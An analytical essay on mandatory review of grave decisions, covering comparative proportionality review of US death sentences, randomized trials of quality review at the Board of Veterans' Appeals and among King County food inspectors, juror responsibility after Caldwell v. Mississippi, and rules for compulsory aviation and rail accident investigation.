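The idea that mandatory review could make death sentences consistent grew out of *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. Justice Potter Stewart compared a death sentence under those laws to being struck by lightning, because juries condemned a few murderers and spared many others whose crimes were just as bad. Georgia's replacement law required the state's supreme court to decide in every death case whether the sentence was "excessive or disproportionate to the penalty imposed in similar cases". The US Supreme Court upheld that law in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), partly because it expected the comparison to catch death sentences imposed by aberrant juries. More than twenty states soon had similar laws.

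*Comparative Review of Death Sentences* (Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth, 1983) describes how a court can make a proper comparison. The court first chooses the features that make another case similar, such as a single victim, an armed robbery and a defendant with no criminal record. It then finds all past cases with those features and calculates the share that ended in a death sentence. It then decides whether that share is so low that the sentence under review is inconsistent with those cases.

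A court can match cases on their facts or on their overall seriousness. If it goes by seriousness, it might treat a double murder as equivalent to the slow and painful killing of one elderly person. Matching on facts is easier to explain, but a court soon runs out of similar cases as it adds more facts to match.

No court had fixed how low is too low. Georgia's once set aside a death sentence for rape when 5 of 14 similar defendants had received one, and upheld another when death was the result in 7 of 14 similar cases. With these rulings as a rough guide, Baldus and colleagues called a sentence presumptively excessive if fewer than 35% of similar cases ended in death, and presumptively even-handed if at least 80% did. (Since 5 out of 14 is 35.7%, the rape sentence that the court set aside would narrowly have passed.)

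The court must first decide which cases to search, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose 40 people commit similar robbery murders for which the law allows a death sentence. Prosecutors seek it for ten of them, juries impose it on six, and one of the six then comes up for review.

| Cases the court searches | Number | Death sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases where death was possible | 40 | 6 | 15% |
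| Only those where the prosecutor sought death | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Only those that ended in a death sentence | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The death sentence looks very unusual in the first row and fairly normal in the second. The third row would show 100% whatever prosecutors and juries did, so a court that looks for comparable cases only among death sentences can never find that one was unusual.

The effect is just as large in real cases. Baldus and colleagues sorted Georgia murders into eight levels by how likely a death sentence was. At the fifth level, 16 of 41 appealed cases (39%) had ended in a death sentence. When they counted only cases in which the prosecutor had sought the death penalty, the figure was 16 of 19 (84%), which is above their threshold for calling a sentence even-handed.

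### Georgia's missing life sentences

The Georgia study covered 594 people convicted of murder between 1973 and 1978, 100 of whom were sentenced to death. For each case, the researchers recorded more than 200 facts that might have counted for or against the defendant. The state's supreme court had compared 68 death sentences with other cases and upheld them, and the researchers repeated this comparison using three methods.

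When researchers matched cases on the facts that seemed to matter most, 25% of the 68 sentences were presumptively excessive and only 10% were presumptively even-handed. When they compared cases using a statistical index of overall seriousness, 13% were presumptively excessive and half were presumptively even-handed. However, they built that index partly from the same sentences they were testing, which tends to make a system look more consistent than it is.

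The court itself found none of the 68 death sentences excessive. For 60 of them, every case it listed as similar had also ended in a death sentence. Across more than 120 reviews, it vacated two death sentences as disproportionate, one because an earlier jury had sentenced the same man to life, and the other because the accomplice who fired the gun had received life.

The court could have found many of the missing life sentences in its own files. An assistant had summarized more than 700 appealed murder cases, whatever the sentence, but the judges seldom asked for a search and apparently relied on their own records and memory. Judges, like other lawyers, usually look for a precedent or two that supports the decision, so a couple of earlier death sentences are enough. Those cases can show that courts have imposed the sentence before, but not how often they spared similar defendants.

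The court openly left out cases that nobody had appealed. Baldus and colleagues suspected that it also ignored cases in which the prosecutor had not sought death. Some of its opinions and the cases it cited were consistent with such a rule, but the researchers could not prove it. Together, the two restrictions would have excluded 84% of the life sentences given to people who could have been sentenced to death.

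### South Carolina and Maryland

South Carolina copied Georgia's law. In *An Examination of Comparatively Excessive Death Sentences in South Carolina 1979-1987*, Paternoster and Kazyaka examined 58 death penalty appeals. The state's supreme court reversed 32 of them because of errors at trial or sentencing. It upheld the other 26 sentences and found none disproportionate. The researchers compared those 26 with 135 people convicted of capital murder between 1977 and 1981. Depending on the method, 35%, 62% or 73% of the sentences fell below the 35% line.

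One of the 26 was Hyman, sentenced to death for his part in killing an elderly man during a robbery. Of 29 cases with the same four main features, two had ended in a death sentence. The court spent two sentences on whether his penalty was proportionate. It called the crime brutal and planned, and did not mention the penalty in any other case.

The narrow comparison pool, which may have been a habit in Georgia, became doctrine in South Carolina. In *State v. Copeland* (1982), the South Carolina court decided to compare death sentences only with other death sentences it had already upheld, reasoning that a jury that chooses death "has spoken unequivocally". Paternoster and Kazyaka reply that a jury that chooses life has spoken just as clearly.

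This rule can make an unusual early sentence the standard for later cases. A month after *Copeland*, the court upheld a death sentence for a robber named Yates, whose accomplice had done the killing. It cited two earlier robbery cases, *Gilbert* and *Thompson*, in which the defendants had also spent time looking for someone to rob. But only about a quarter of defendants in cases like those had been sentenced to death. Each unusual sentence the court upheld gave it a precedent for upholding the next, so its rulings could agree with one another while moving further from what most juries did.

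*The Maryland Proportionality Review Project*, a master's thesis (Philofsky, 2006), found that Maryland's highest court vacated no death sentence as disproportionate between 1978 and 1992, when the law required the court to compare each sentence with those in similar cases. Of 26 sentences the court upheld under that law, 11 fell below the 35% line. That figure is uncertain because, for four of the 11, the closest match produced at most one comparable case.

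Unlike the other two courts, Maryland's court regularly cited life sentences as well as death sentences, but it still vacated no death sentences in these reviews. In the case of Tyrone Gilliam, who kidnapped, robbed and shot a woman, the court said that a "significant number" of murders involving robbery or kidnapping had led to death sentences. Philofsky counted 148 earlier robbery murders eligible for the death penalty, of which 26 (18%) had ended in a death sentence. Among kidnapping murders, 6 of 12 had. The court never said what share would be too low, so almost any number could count as significant. Maryland executed Gilliam in 1998.

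| State | Sentences upheld and re-examined | Share below the 35% line | Vacated by the court as disproportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 68 | 13% to 25% | 2 in more than 120 reviews |
| South Carolina | 26 | 35% to 73% | None |
| Maryland | 26 | 42% | None |

The differences between the states may reflect the researchers' methods more than the courts' behavior. The finding that few sentences were vacated is much more certain. Philofsky also cites a 1988 comparison of states by Sprenger, which found that courts that looked only at death sentences vacated far fewer as excessive than courts that also considered life sentences. The set of cases a court compares therefore seems to affect how often it vacates sentences, although Maryland shows that a wider set is not enough by itself.

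### Excessive sentences removed for other reasons

Judges who think a death sentence is too harsh compared with sentences for similar murders can look for a mistake in the trial and reverse on that ground, which spares them a difficult argument about which murders are alike.

There is some evidence that judges used procedural errors to reverse sentences they considered disproportionate. In Georgia, the court cited procedural errors in reversing 15 of the 38 death sentences (39%) in groups of cases where death sentences were rare, and 11 of the other 62 (18%). In South Carolina, when researchers matched cases on their facts, 63% of the sentences the court reversed were excessive, compared with 35% of those it upheld. Weaker cases may also contain more trial errors, so the pattern does not prove that the judges were reacting to disproportion. In either case, full review removed more excessive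 sentences than the official count of two suggests.

Reversing death sentences for procedural errors is an unreliable way to remove excessive ones. It doesn't help a prisoner whose sentence is excessive but whose trial was fair. The prosecutor can also seek death again after a procedural reversal. Of the 28 people in South Carolina whom courts had resentenced after a reversal, 17 were sentenced to death again.

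### Whether murders can be compared at all

Barry Latzer, the political scientist who recalculated the national reversal figures, argued in 2001 that courts cannot make death sentences consistent by comparing cases, because murders differ in endless ways and nobody has an objective method for deciding which differences matter. In his view, a court that compares murders is making a moral judgment and presenting it as a calculation.

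The South Carolina figures partly support him. For one prisoner, Kornahrens, five of the six cases with the same main facts had ended in death, which makes his sentence look entirely normal. When Paternoster and Kazyaka matched him on overall seriousness instead, two of the 11 comparable cases had ended in death. For another prisoner, Koon, the share of comparable cases ending in death was 59% when they matched on one fact, 62% on two and 20% on three.

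However, the methods disagreed mainly about cases in the middle, and their results matched for 16 of the 26 sentences. Nine were excessive by all three methods, mostly for robbery murders without unusual violence, and seven were in line with other cases, mostly for especially brutal killings. A court that acted only when every reasonable method gave the same answer would leave a good deal of inconsistency in place, but it would have struck down nine sentences where South Carolina's court struck down none. Philofsky also cites the legal scholar Penny White's reply that courts already make equally difficult comparisons when they review punitive damages.

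New Jersey made the most quantitative attempt. Its supreme court appointed Baldus to design a system with a database of murders eligible for the death penalty, including those where the prosecutor had not sought it. In 1992 the legislature told the court to compare death sentences only with other death sentences, but the court kept using the wider pool. Juries had passed too few death sentences to support models with many variables, so in 1999 the court dropped its more elaborate tests and kept the simplest, which groups cases by their main facts. It vacated one sentence as disproportionate, in 2002, and the state abolished the death penalty in 2007.

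Despite all this work, the New Jersey court overturned only one death sentence as disproportionate. This could mean that the state's death sentences were fairly consistent to begin with, that the court was timid, or that Latzer was right. The state had few death sentences, and its court overturned most of them on other grounds, so its experience cannot settle the matter.

Other states made less use of proportionality review. Missouri's supreme court formally excluded from its comparisons cases in which no jury had chosen between death and prison, over Judge Robert Seiler's dissent. Philofsky cites Wallace and Sorensen's research on the Missouri court as evidence that outsiders can measure proportionality even where judges say it is too difficult.

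Washington had an unusually wide pool of cases to compare because trial judges there filed a report on everyone convicted of aggravated murder, whatever the sentence. Its supreme court never vacated a death sentence as disproportionate either, and in 2004 the political scientist Timothy Kaufman-Osborn questioned whether its comparisons made sentencing fair, as they were meant to. In 2006 the court voted five to four to uphold a death sentence for a triple murder, although Gary Ridgway had received a life sentence in a plea bargain after admitting to 48 murders. In 2018 it stopped trying to correct sentences individually and struck down the state's death penalty as arbitrary and racially biased.

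### States that gave up the comparison

In *Pulley v. Harris* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution does not require courts to compare every death sentence with the sentences in similar cases. A California prisoner had objected that his state's courts did not do this. The Supreme Court ruled that California had enough other safeguards, including a rule that a jury must find at least one listed aggravating circumstance before it can consider death. It left open whether a state with weaker safeguards would need the comparison. A few states then repealed their requirement, including Maryland in 1992.

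Florida's supreme court had adopted the comparison on its own initiative, without a statute requiring it, and had used it to reduce death sentences to life far more readily than Georgia's did. The court abandoned it in *Lawrence v. State* (2020). Florida's constitution requires state judges to read the ban on cruel and unusual punishment in line with US Supreme Court decisions, and the majority concluded that after *Pulley* they had no authority to go further. Justice Jorge Labarga argued in dissent that the court was dismantling an important safeguard.

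The effect on Florida's sentences is still unclear. Prisoners have lost a ground of appeal that used to succeed, but in 2023 the state also cut the number of jurors needed to recommend death from twelve to eight. That change would be expected to produce more death sentences, and more unusual ones, whatever the supreme court did, so a count of reversals before and after 2020 would mix the effects of the two changes. It would be more informative to apply the old comparison to the sentences the court has upheld since 2020 and count how many would have failed.

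### Lenient decisions that nobody reviews

Much of the inconsistency in Georgia arose before any death sentence was imposed, when prosecutors decided whether to seek one. They sought death in only 40% of the cases where the law allowed it, and no higher court reviewed that choice. When they did not seek death, the defendant automatically received life.

The victim's race affected who was sentenced to death. Courts imposed death sentences on 24% of people convicted of killing white victims and 6% of those convicted of killing black victims. Most of the gap came from prosecutors' decisions about when to seek death. Among murders with three statutory aggravating circumstances, prosecutors sought death in 74% of cases with a white victim and 39% of those with a black victim. After Baldus and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the cases, the odds that a prosecutor would seek death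 were still about 2.7 times higher if the victim was white.

A court that reads only the files of condemned prisoners would struggle to notice unequal treatment. Each file might describe a terrible murder, a fair trial and a sentence that the law allows. The evidence is in the files of people who did much the same thing and went to prison, and those cases are not automatically reviewed. Georgia's statute required trial judges to fill in a detailed questionnaire for the state supreme court in every case that ended in a death sentence, but not in those that ended in a prison sentence.

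A court can make the comparison from a short, standard record of each case in which the grave outcome was possible, including cases that nobody appealed, without reviewing the lenient cases in full. It also needs to decide in advance how rare an outcome must be to count as excessive, which Maryland's court never did.

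## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments on review

American states differ in much more than how they review death sentences, and China changed its policy on executions at about the same time as its rule on review, so the effect of review is hard to isolate in either country. Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance determines which decisions are checked, the checked and unchecked decisions should otherwise be alike, and a later difference between them is probably due to the check. No government is likely to assign reviews of death sentences at random, but the American board that decides veterans' appeals randomly selected cases for compulsory review for well over a decade, and a county in Washington State randomly chose half its food inspectors to compare their judgments with one another. Both trials concern routine decisions, and they had very different results.

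### A lottery at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs refuses a claim for disability benefits, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If he loses there, he can go on to a federal court, which often *remands* the case, meaning that it sends the case back to the Board for more work. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), about 90 judges at the Board historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, and a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve. (The department's inspector general estimated that 7% of the cases counted as resolved in one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died waiting.)

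The Board began a quality review programme in 1998. It picked between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, rather than by severity, and sent them to a team of full-time staff lawyers, who looked for legal errors. If they found one, they wrote to the judge so he could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Nobody had to request this review, so it was a kind of mandatory review, though a weak one, because the lawyers could advise the judge but not overrule him.

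In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the lottery to test whether the programme worked. One of the colleagues, David Ames, had once run the review office. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, they found no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed to the court about as often, and the court remanded about the same share of cases, whether or not the team had examined the draft.

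A check like this can help only in the few cases where the reviewers find a mistake, so even a good programme would have a small average effect. Suppose the team faults 70 drafts out of 1,000, and the court would ordinarily remand 75 of the 1,000 decisions. If the court would remand the faulted drafts at the same rate as the rest, correcting all 70 would prevent about five remands. But the lottery must have picked roughly 30,000 cases or more, which is enough to detect a fall from 75 remands per 1,000 to 70. The faulted drafts should also have been worse than average, which would make the fall larger. The null result is therefore good evidence that the reviews did little for the veterans whose cases the Board selected.

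Comparing reviewed with unreviewed drafts cannot show whether the programme deterred errors, because every judge faced the same chance of review. If the programme had made all the judges more careful, the unreviewed drafts would have improved too. There is little reason to expect a strong deterrent effect, though. In Shavell's model, random checks deter bad decisions only if they are frequent or carry a heavy penalty. The Board examined at most one draft in ten and responded to errors with a memorandum.

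### The accuracy rate

For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, note that the Board counted a decision as accurate if it was "deficiency free", which in practice meant that its own reviewers had found nothing they were willing to call an error. When veterans appealed decisions that had passed this test, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them.

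That comparison is less damning than it looks, because veterans chose which decisions to appeal, and the ones they did not appeal may all have been sound. The lottery provides better evidence. The court remanded the examined cases no less often than the others, which suggests that the review did not catch the faults the court cared about.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same reviews to correct errors and to calculate its accuracy rate, so every recorded error made the Board look worse. The rate also affected the Board's funding. The reviewers applied a very deferential standard, which kept the rate high and left most faults uncorrected. Ames told Stanford News that some of the Board's best lawyers had spent their time "producing an essentially arbitrary number". Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA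 misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

The Board still checks a random sample of its draft decisions. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a sample of about 300 drafts a month, or between 3% and 4% of the Board's decisions. The reviewers look only for errors they consider "undebatable", and most of the team and its head must agree before they tell the judge. The judge can ignore them, and the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections.

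GAO also found that a single official calculated the accuracy rate and that nobody checked his work. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO asked about. In 2022 the team found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts it sampled from cases under a new appeals law, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's target of 92%. Yet between 2019 and 2022 the court remanded, at least in part, over 80% of the cases that veterans took to it.

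About three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for these remands were that it had not explained its findings well enough. Board officials told GAO that this standard is subjective, and that the two sides' lawyers often agree on a remand in mediation before a judge has looked at the case. Their objection has some merit, because a poorly explained decision can still be right. But the subjective standard also helps explain why the review achieved so little. Whether an explanation is good enough is nearly always debatable, so a team that records only undebatable errors will pass most of the decisions the court later sends back.

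The Board also did not check whether its judges decided similar cases alike. GAO recommended that it study how to do so, but the Board refused. According to GAO, officials said that judges should be independent and that it would be wrong to force them to be consistent. Studying consistency would not force it on anyone, however. The Board did agree to find out what happens to the reviewers' advice, and by June 2024 it required judges to reply to that advice in writing. A bill introduced in June 2025 would direct the Board to measure and correct errors in its decisions (congress.wiki, *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025*, 2025).

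### Inspectors who compare notes

Restaurant inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, normally work alone. In 2014 the county began working with Daniel Ho, the lead author of the veterans study, on a trial of what he calls peer review. Ho (2017) reports in *Does Peer Review Work?* that the county randomly assigned half its inspectors to take part. He explains elsewhere that these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair inspected restaurants together, took turns leading, and scored violations separately before comparing answers. The staff then discussed hard cases at weekly meetings and wrote guidance on them.

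The two inspectors disagreed in 60% of the joint inspections, although they were observing the same kitchen at the same time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that the disagreements concerned major items in the health code and occurred even when the inspectors agreed about the risks to food. Elias managed the county's food programme. An inspector quoted by the regulation blog Notice & Comment called the comparisons a "wake-up call". The blog also reports that the model code on which such rules are based runs to nearly 800 pages.

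This is an unusually direct measure of inconsistency because both inspectors assessed the same case, whereas comparisons of death sentences are always open to the objection that no two murders are alike. It also gives a minimum number of errors. If each disagreement had only one right answer, at least 60 of the 200 assessments made in every 100 joint inspections contained an error.

To measure the effect of peer review, Ho analysed more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and their results also seemed to vary less from one inspector to another. According to Stanford Lawyer, most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which brought the lenient inspectors closer to the strict ones.

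The effect appeared in ordinary inspections, when no colleague was present, so the inspectors had apparently changed how they applied the code and were not just behaving well under observation. The evidence on consistency is weaker than the total of 28,000 inspections suggests, because the county assigned inspectors, not individual inspections, to the two groups, and a few unusual inspectors can shift an average. Ho writes only that peer review "appeared" to reduce variability, and a good deal of variability remained afterwards.

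The trial also cannot show that the stricter inspectors were right. If they had been citing harmless conditions, peer review would have made the lenient inspectors more consistent with them but less accurate. Citing more violations is probably an improvement when inspectors have been overlooking health risks, but nobody measured whether peer review reduced illness.

Managers liked the programme and extended it to every inspector, including those in the control group, on a monthly or two-monthly schedule. With no control group left, it was no longer possible to measure how long the effect lasted.

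### Separate reviewers and peers

The two trials differ in too many ways besides the type of review to show that discussion among colleagues works and checks by a separate office do not.

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | King County |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | Draft decisions | Inspectors |
| Evidence available to the second person | The draft and the case file | The same kitchen at the same time |
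| Faults that counted | Legal errors, judged deferentially | Any difference in scoring |
| What followed | A memorandum to one judge | Discussion, training and written guidance |
| Outcome measured | Appeals and remands in the same case | Violations and variation in later, separate inspections |
| Result | No appreciable effect | 17% to 19% more violations, and apparently less variation |

The last two rows matter most. Ho and colleagues tested whether a check improved the decision that the reviewers had examined, while the King County trial tested whether people did better work afterwards. The Board's check might also have failed to improve later work, and peer review might not have reduced appeals by veterans.

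Still, King County looked for disagreement where the right answer was open to argument, which the Board avoided doing. Its managers learned which rules their staff read differently and could clarify those rules for everyone. A reviewing body that corrects one file at a time may never learn this, nor may a court that reviews death sentences without comparing them with similar cases.

The county's next reform suggests that inspectors can become more lenient when their findings have larger consequences. The county began posting a rating at each restaurant's entrance, in phases so that researchers could compare areas. Ho and Elias report that inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. Separate observers, who did not report to the restaurants, found no appreciable change in how safely the restaurants handled food. Inspectors seem to have held back once a citation could lose a restaurant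 its good rating, much as judges might choose a sentence just below the threshold for review.

### Telling jurors that someone else will check

Conversely, a first decider who knows that a higher court must review the gravest decisions may be tempted to impose one because it will be reviewed. The leading case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985).

Bobby Caldwell shot the owner of a grocery store during a robbery. His lawyers told the jury that his life was in its hands. The prosecutor called this unfair because the state's supreme court would automatically review a death sentence, and the trial judge agreed, in front of the jurors, that they should know about the review. The jury sentenced Caldwell to death. The state court split four to four on the sentence, which left it in place, but the U.S. Supreme Court set it aside by five votes to three. It held that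 a death sentence is invalid if the jury has been led to believe that responsibility for the decision lies elsewhere.

The majority gave several reasons to fear a bias towards death sentences. An appeal court presumes that the jury was right and is badly placed to show mercy to someone it has never seen. Jurors who do not know this may leave the decision to the court, which will not make it, and a man could be executed without anybody having decided that he should die. Jurors might also vote for death to express their disgust at a crime, trusting the court to reduce the sentence. In a divided jury, those who want death could use the promise of review to persuade those who hesitate.

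Another of the Court's reasons applies to any system that reviews only severe outcomes. If a higher court reviews death sentences but not life sentences, a juror who wants the higher court to make the decision has to vote for death. Reviewing every capital murder conviction, whatever the sentence, would remove that incentive.

The ruling still allows a state to describe the review accurately, because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, objected only to the prosecutor's misleading account of it. She later wrote, in *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), that an accurate description might weaken jurors' sense of responsibility, "though we can never know for sure".

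Interviews with capital jurors offer some support for the Court's fears. *Where's the Buck?* (Hoffmann, 1995) draws on interviews in Indiana, where the jury only recommended a sentence to the judge. Virtually all the jurors said it was hard to accept responsibility for the defendant's fate. Most juries also seemed to include one to four people who were more troubled than the rest. A promise of review would presumably be most likely to sway these jurors, although they did not always favour a life sentence. Hoffmann concludes that jurors will use almost any information, even if it is accurate, to play down their own part. He proposes that judges firmly tell every capital jury that the responsibility belongs to each of its members.

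However, Hoffmann had no comparison group of jurors who thought their decision was final, and he says his evidence does not show how a weaker sense of responsibility affects the sentence. The psychologist Sherman, in *The Capital Jury Project*, predicts that jurors who feel less responsible will impose more death sentences. He infers this from research on other kinds of decision, which found that people who feel less responsible are generally more willing to expose themselves to negative consequences. He also expects each additional chance of appeal to weaken jurors' sense of responsibility further. If he is right, some of the death sentences that courts overturn exist only because juries expected a review. Sherman also points out that nobody knows the correct number of death sentences, so a rise would not by itself prove that juries were making more mistakes.

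Mock trials could test the prediction. Researchers would give every jury the same evidence, tell half that a higher court will review any death sentence, and compare the results. To measure error as well as severity, they would need some cases with a known right answer, such as one in which the prosecution has failed to prove an essential fact. But mock jurors know that nobody will die, so it is hard to reproduce the dread that makes real jurors want to hand the decision to someone else.

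### When a second check makes the first one worse

Unlike jurors, judges risk damage to their reputation when they are reversed. In *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, a draft they wrote before running their experiment, Feess and Sarel (2015) compare a judge to someone typing on a phone that corrects spelling. The correction makes careful typing less necessary, but if the phone also beeps at each correction and the boss can hear it, the typist has a new reason to take care.

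In their model, a judge's work may also help the higher court. Suppose an extra day on a case raises the trial judge's chance of being right from 80% to 90%, and a higher court then reviews the case automatically. The chance of a reversal is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, where *p* is the trial judge's chance of being right and *a* is the higher court's, because a reversal occurs whenever one of them is right and the other wrong.

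| Review | Final result right, without and with the extra day | Chance of reversal, without and with the extra day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 90% | None |
| By a court that gathers its own evidence | 95%, 95% | 23%, 14% |
| By a court that depends on the trial record | 80%, 95% | 32%, 14% |

With no review, the trial judge's extra day of work makes the right result ten percentage points more likely. If the higher court starts afresh and gets 95% of cases right whatever the trial judge did, the extra day does not affect the result. The only reason to work it would then be to avoid a reversal, so a judge who cared only about justice would not. If the higher court relies on the evidence he collects, the extra day makes the right result 15 points more likely, so review gives him more reason to work than he had without it.

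These effects are strongest under mandatory review, because the judge knows that the higher court will see the case. Under a system of appeals, they weaken as the chance that nobody appeals rises. The model therefore implies that a reviewing body that investigates for itself can find evidence the first decider missed or hid, but also makes the first decider's diligence less important. Feess and Sarel expect this to be a bigger problem in civil-law countries, where appeal courts often reconsider the whole case, than in common-law countries, where they mostly rely on the trial court's findings of fact.

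Chopard and colleagues found that appeals make conscientious judges less careful, using a model that treated the higher court's accuracy as fixed and assumed that nobody appeals against a correct decision. Feess and Sarel also show that this result can change if either assumption is dropped.

Feess and Sarel planned a laboratory test because there is no comparison group of real judges who work without appeals. Participants acting as judges would choose how much costly effort to put into a case that affected other participants. Some would face an appeal and others would not, and the researchers would vary how much the judge's effort helped the appeal court and whether a reversal cost the judge anything. The published paper, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, reports that judges put in more effort when they could lose reputation and when their effort was more strongly linked to the appeal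 court's accuracy. Participants' concern for others also mattered.

This is evidence against the view that a second check always makes the first decider lazy. But participants in an experiment stand to gain or lose only a small sum, and they cannot become numb from years of similar cases. The design also replaced the appeal court with a computer that reversed decisions at random, with probabilities that the researchers set and the participants knew. This let the researchers control the court's accuracy exactly, but it left out the possibility that reviewers become less careful because they assume the judge was careful. If the judge and the reviewer each rely on the other, they may do worse than one person working alone.

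The German court records studied by Berlemann and Christmann agree with the laboratory findings. Judges worked less on cases that were unlikely to be appealed, even after allowing for the complexity of the cases. But fear of reversal can also bias judges when the parties choose whether to appeal. In a formal model by Hubert, a trial judge who has no personal bias but strongly dislikes being reversed starts to favour the richer side, because that side is better able to appeal. Mandatory review would remove this reason for favouring the richer side, since the case goes to a higher court whoever loses.

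### Responsibility and accountability

The fears in *Caldwell* and the laboratory results are compatible. Review makes the first decider less responsible for the outcome, since somebody else can still prevent a mistake, but it can also make him more accountable, if he has to explain his decision to someone who may criticise it. Sherman argues that people who feel personally responsible take longer over a judgment and avoid some of the biases of quick decisions, citing a 1987 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Jae Kim in which participants predicted other people's personalities.

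Mandatory review takes responsibility away from a capital jury while adding almost no accountability. The jury usually gives no reasons, it disbands after the trial, and no juror's career suffers if a court overturns the sentence years later. A judge who must write a reasoned judgment and will hear about a reversal is much better placed to learn from it. The Indian trial judges who repeatedly broke the Supreme Court's sentencing rules may be in a position closer to the jurors', because a High Court takes almost three years to respond.

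The veterans' board's review process seems to have put little pressure on its judges. They knew that a reviewer might look at a draft, but reviewers held back from criticism, and nobody checked whether judges acted on the little criticism they received. More frequent reviews of the same kind would have cost more without giving anybody a stronger reason to be careful.

A court could run a randomised trial on grave decisions without taking review away from anyone. It could keep automatic review for every death sentence and add it, by lottery, for a tenth of the life sentences that nobody has appealed. The results would give an estimate of how many serious mistakes go unchallenged, and the case for mandatory review largely depends on that number. The court could also test whether the prospect of review changes how judges work by telling randomly chosen trial courts in advance that a higher court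 would examine all their life sentences. Independent readers who did not know which courts had been told could then compare the quality of the original judgments.

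## Mandatory investigation of the worst accidents in transport, health care and computer security

When an airliner crashes, the country where it crashed has to investigate, so an outside body examines the accident without anyone having to file an appeal. Governments have followed common rules for these investigations since 1951.

An accident investigation examines an event rather than a decision, so there is no verdict to uphold and no reversal rate to count. Investigators also have no fixed record to work from and have to collect the evidence before it disappears. They aim to prevent the next accident, so an air crash investigation mostly helps future passengers. Unlike a condemned man, who can appeal, these passengers don't know that they need the investigation and so cannot ask for it. Shavell's argument for leaving review to the losing party is therefore much weaker here.

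### Which accidents investigators must examine

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for aviation. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), an accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone, causes major structural damage to the aircraft, or leaves it missing. The threshold is fairly low, since a passenger's broken arm in turbulence counts as a serious injury.

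The annex also covers *serious incidents*, in which an accident very nearly happened. Countries must investigate these if the aircraft's maximum take-off mass is over 2,250 kg, and ICAO recommends that they also investigate those involving lighter aircraft. According to the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". If a faulty valve sticks on 20 flights and people are hurt on one of them, investigators who act on danger rather than only on injuries have 20 cases to learn from instead of one, and they can start before anyone is hurt.

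In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, so a threshold based on serious injury would have excluded the case, but the damage to the aircraft qualified it as an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American investigator, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It added that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

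ICAO introduced rules on serious incidents in 1994 and made investigation compulsory for those involving heavier aircraft in 2010. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires an investigation of every accident and serious incident involving the aircraft it covers. But BEA (2024), the French investigator, notes that a 2018 amendment lets authorities skip cases involving light aircraft if nobody died or was seriously injured.

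European railways have a higher threshold. *Accident and Incident Investigation*, a chapter of the EU's 2016 rail safety directive, makes investigation compulsory after a "serious accident". The directive defines this as a collision or derailment that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or does at least €2 million of damage, or any other accident with the same consequences and obvious implications for safety.

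| System | Investigators must examine | They may choose to examine |
|---|---|---|
| International aviation, over 2,250 kg | Accidents and serious incidents | Lesser incidents |
| International aviation, lighter aircraft | Accidents | Serious incidents (recommended) and lesser incidents |
| EU aviation, manned aircraft up to 2,250 kg | Accidents that kill or seriously injure someone | Other accidents and incidents |
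| European rail | Serious accidents | Events that could have become serious accidents |
| US aviation | All civil accidents | Some incidents |
| US roads | No general category | Selected crashes |

When a European rail investigator can choose whether to investigate an event, it must consider how serious the event was, whether it belongs to a series, and how it affects safety. It must also consider requests from rail companies, the safety regulator and governments, but the list does not include requests from injured passengers or bereaved families.

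Investigators must interpret even a compulsory threshold. NIB Network's *Guidance on the decision to investigate accidents and incidents* (2022), written for Europe's national rail investigators, is 41 pages long and gives definitions and examples for each type of accident.

### A thousand small cases

The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones. It had 416 staff in September 2025, down from 445 in the previous financial year, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Ewing's *No DOGE cuts at NTSB* reports that the agency's head told Congress earlier in 2025 that it had 427 staff, against a target of 485 to 500.

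The NTSB manages its caseload by varying how much work it does on each case. A major crash gets a team of specialists in engines, weather, human performance and other fields. A private or training flight often gets one investigator, who gathers the facts, consults specialists where necessary and determines the probable cause. In the year to September 2025, the aviation office issued 1,182 reports that gave only the facts and probable cause. Another six reports identified wider safety issues and led to 44 recommendations.

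The office has about 132 full-time posts and a budget of $40 million, so it produces roughly nine reports a year for each post, at about $34,000 each. (This leaves out the laboratories, which have their own budget, and ignores the time spent on foreign cases.)

About one report in 200 led to a recommendation. As with reversal rates, a low share is expected when investigators examine everything.

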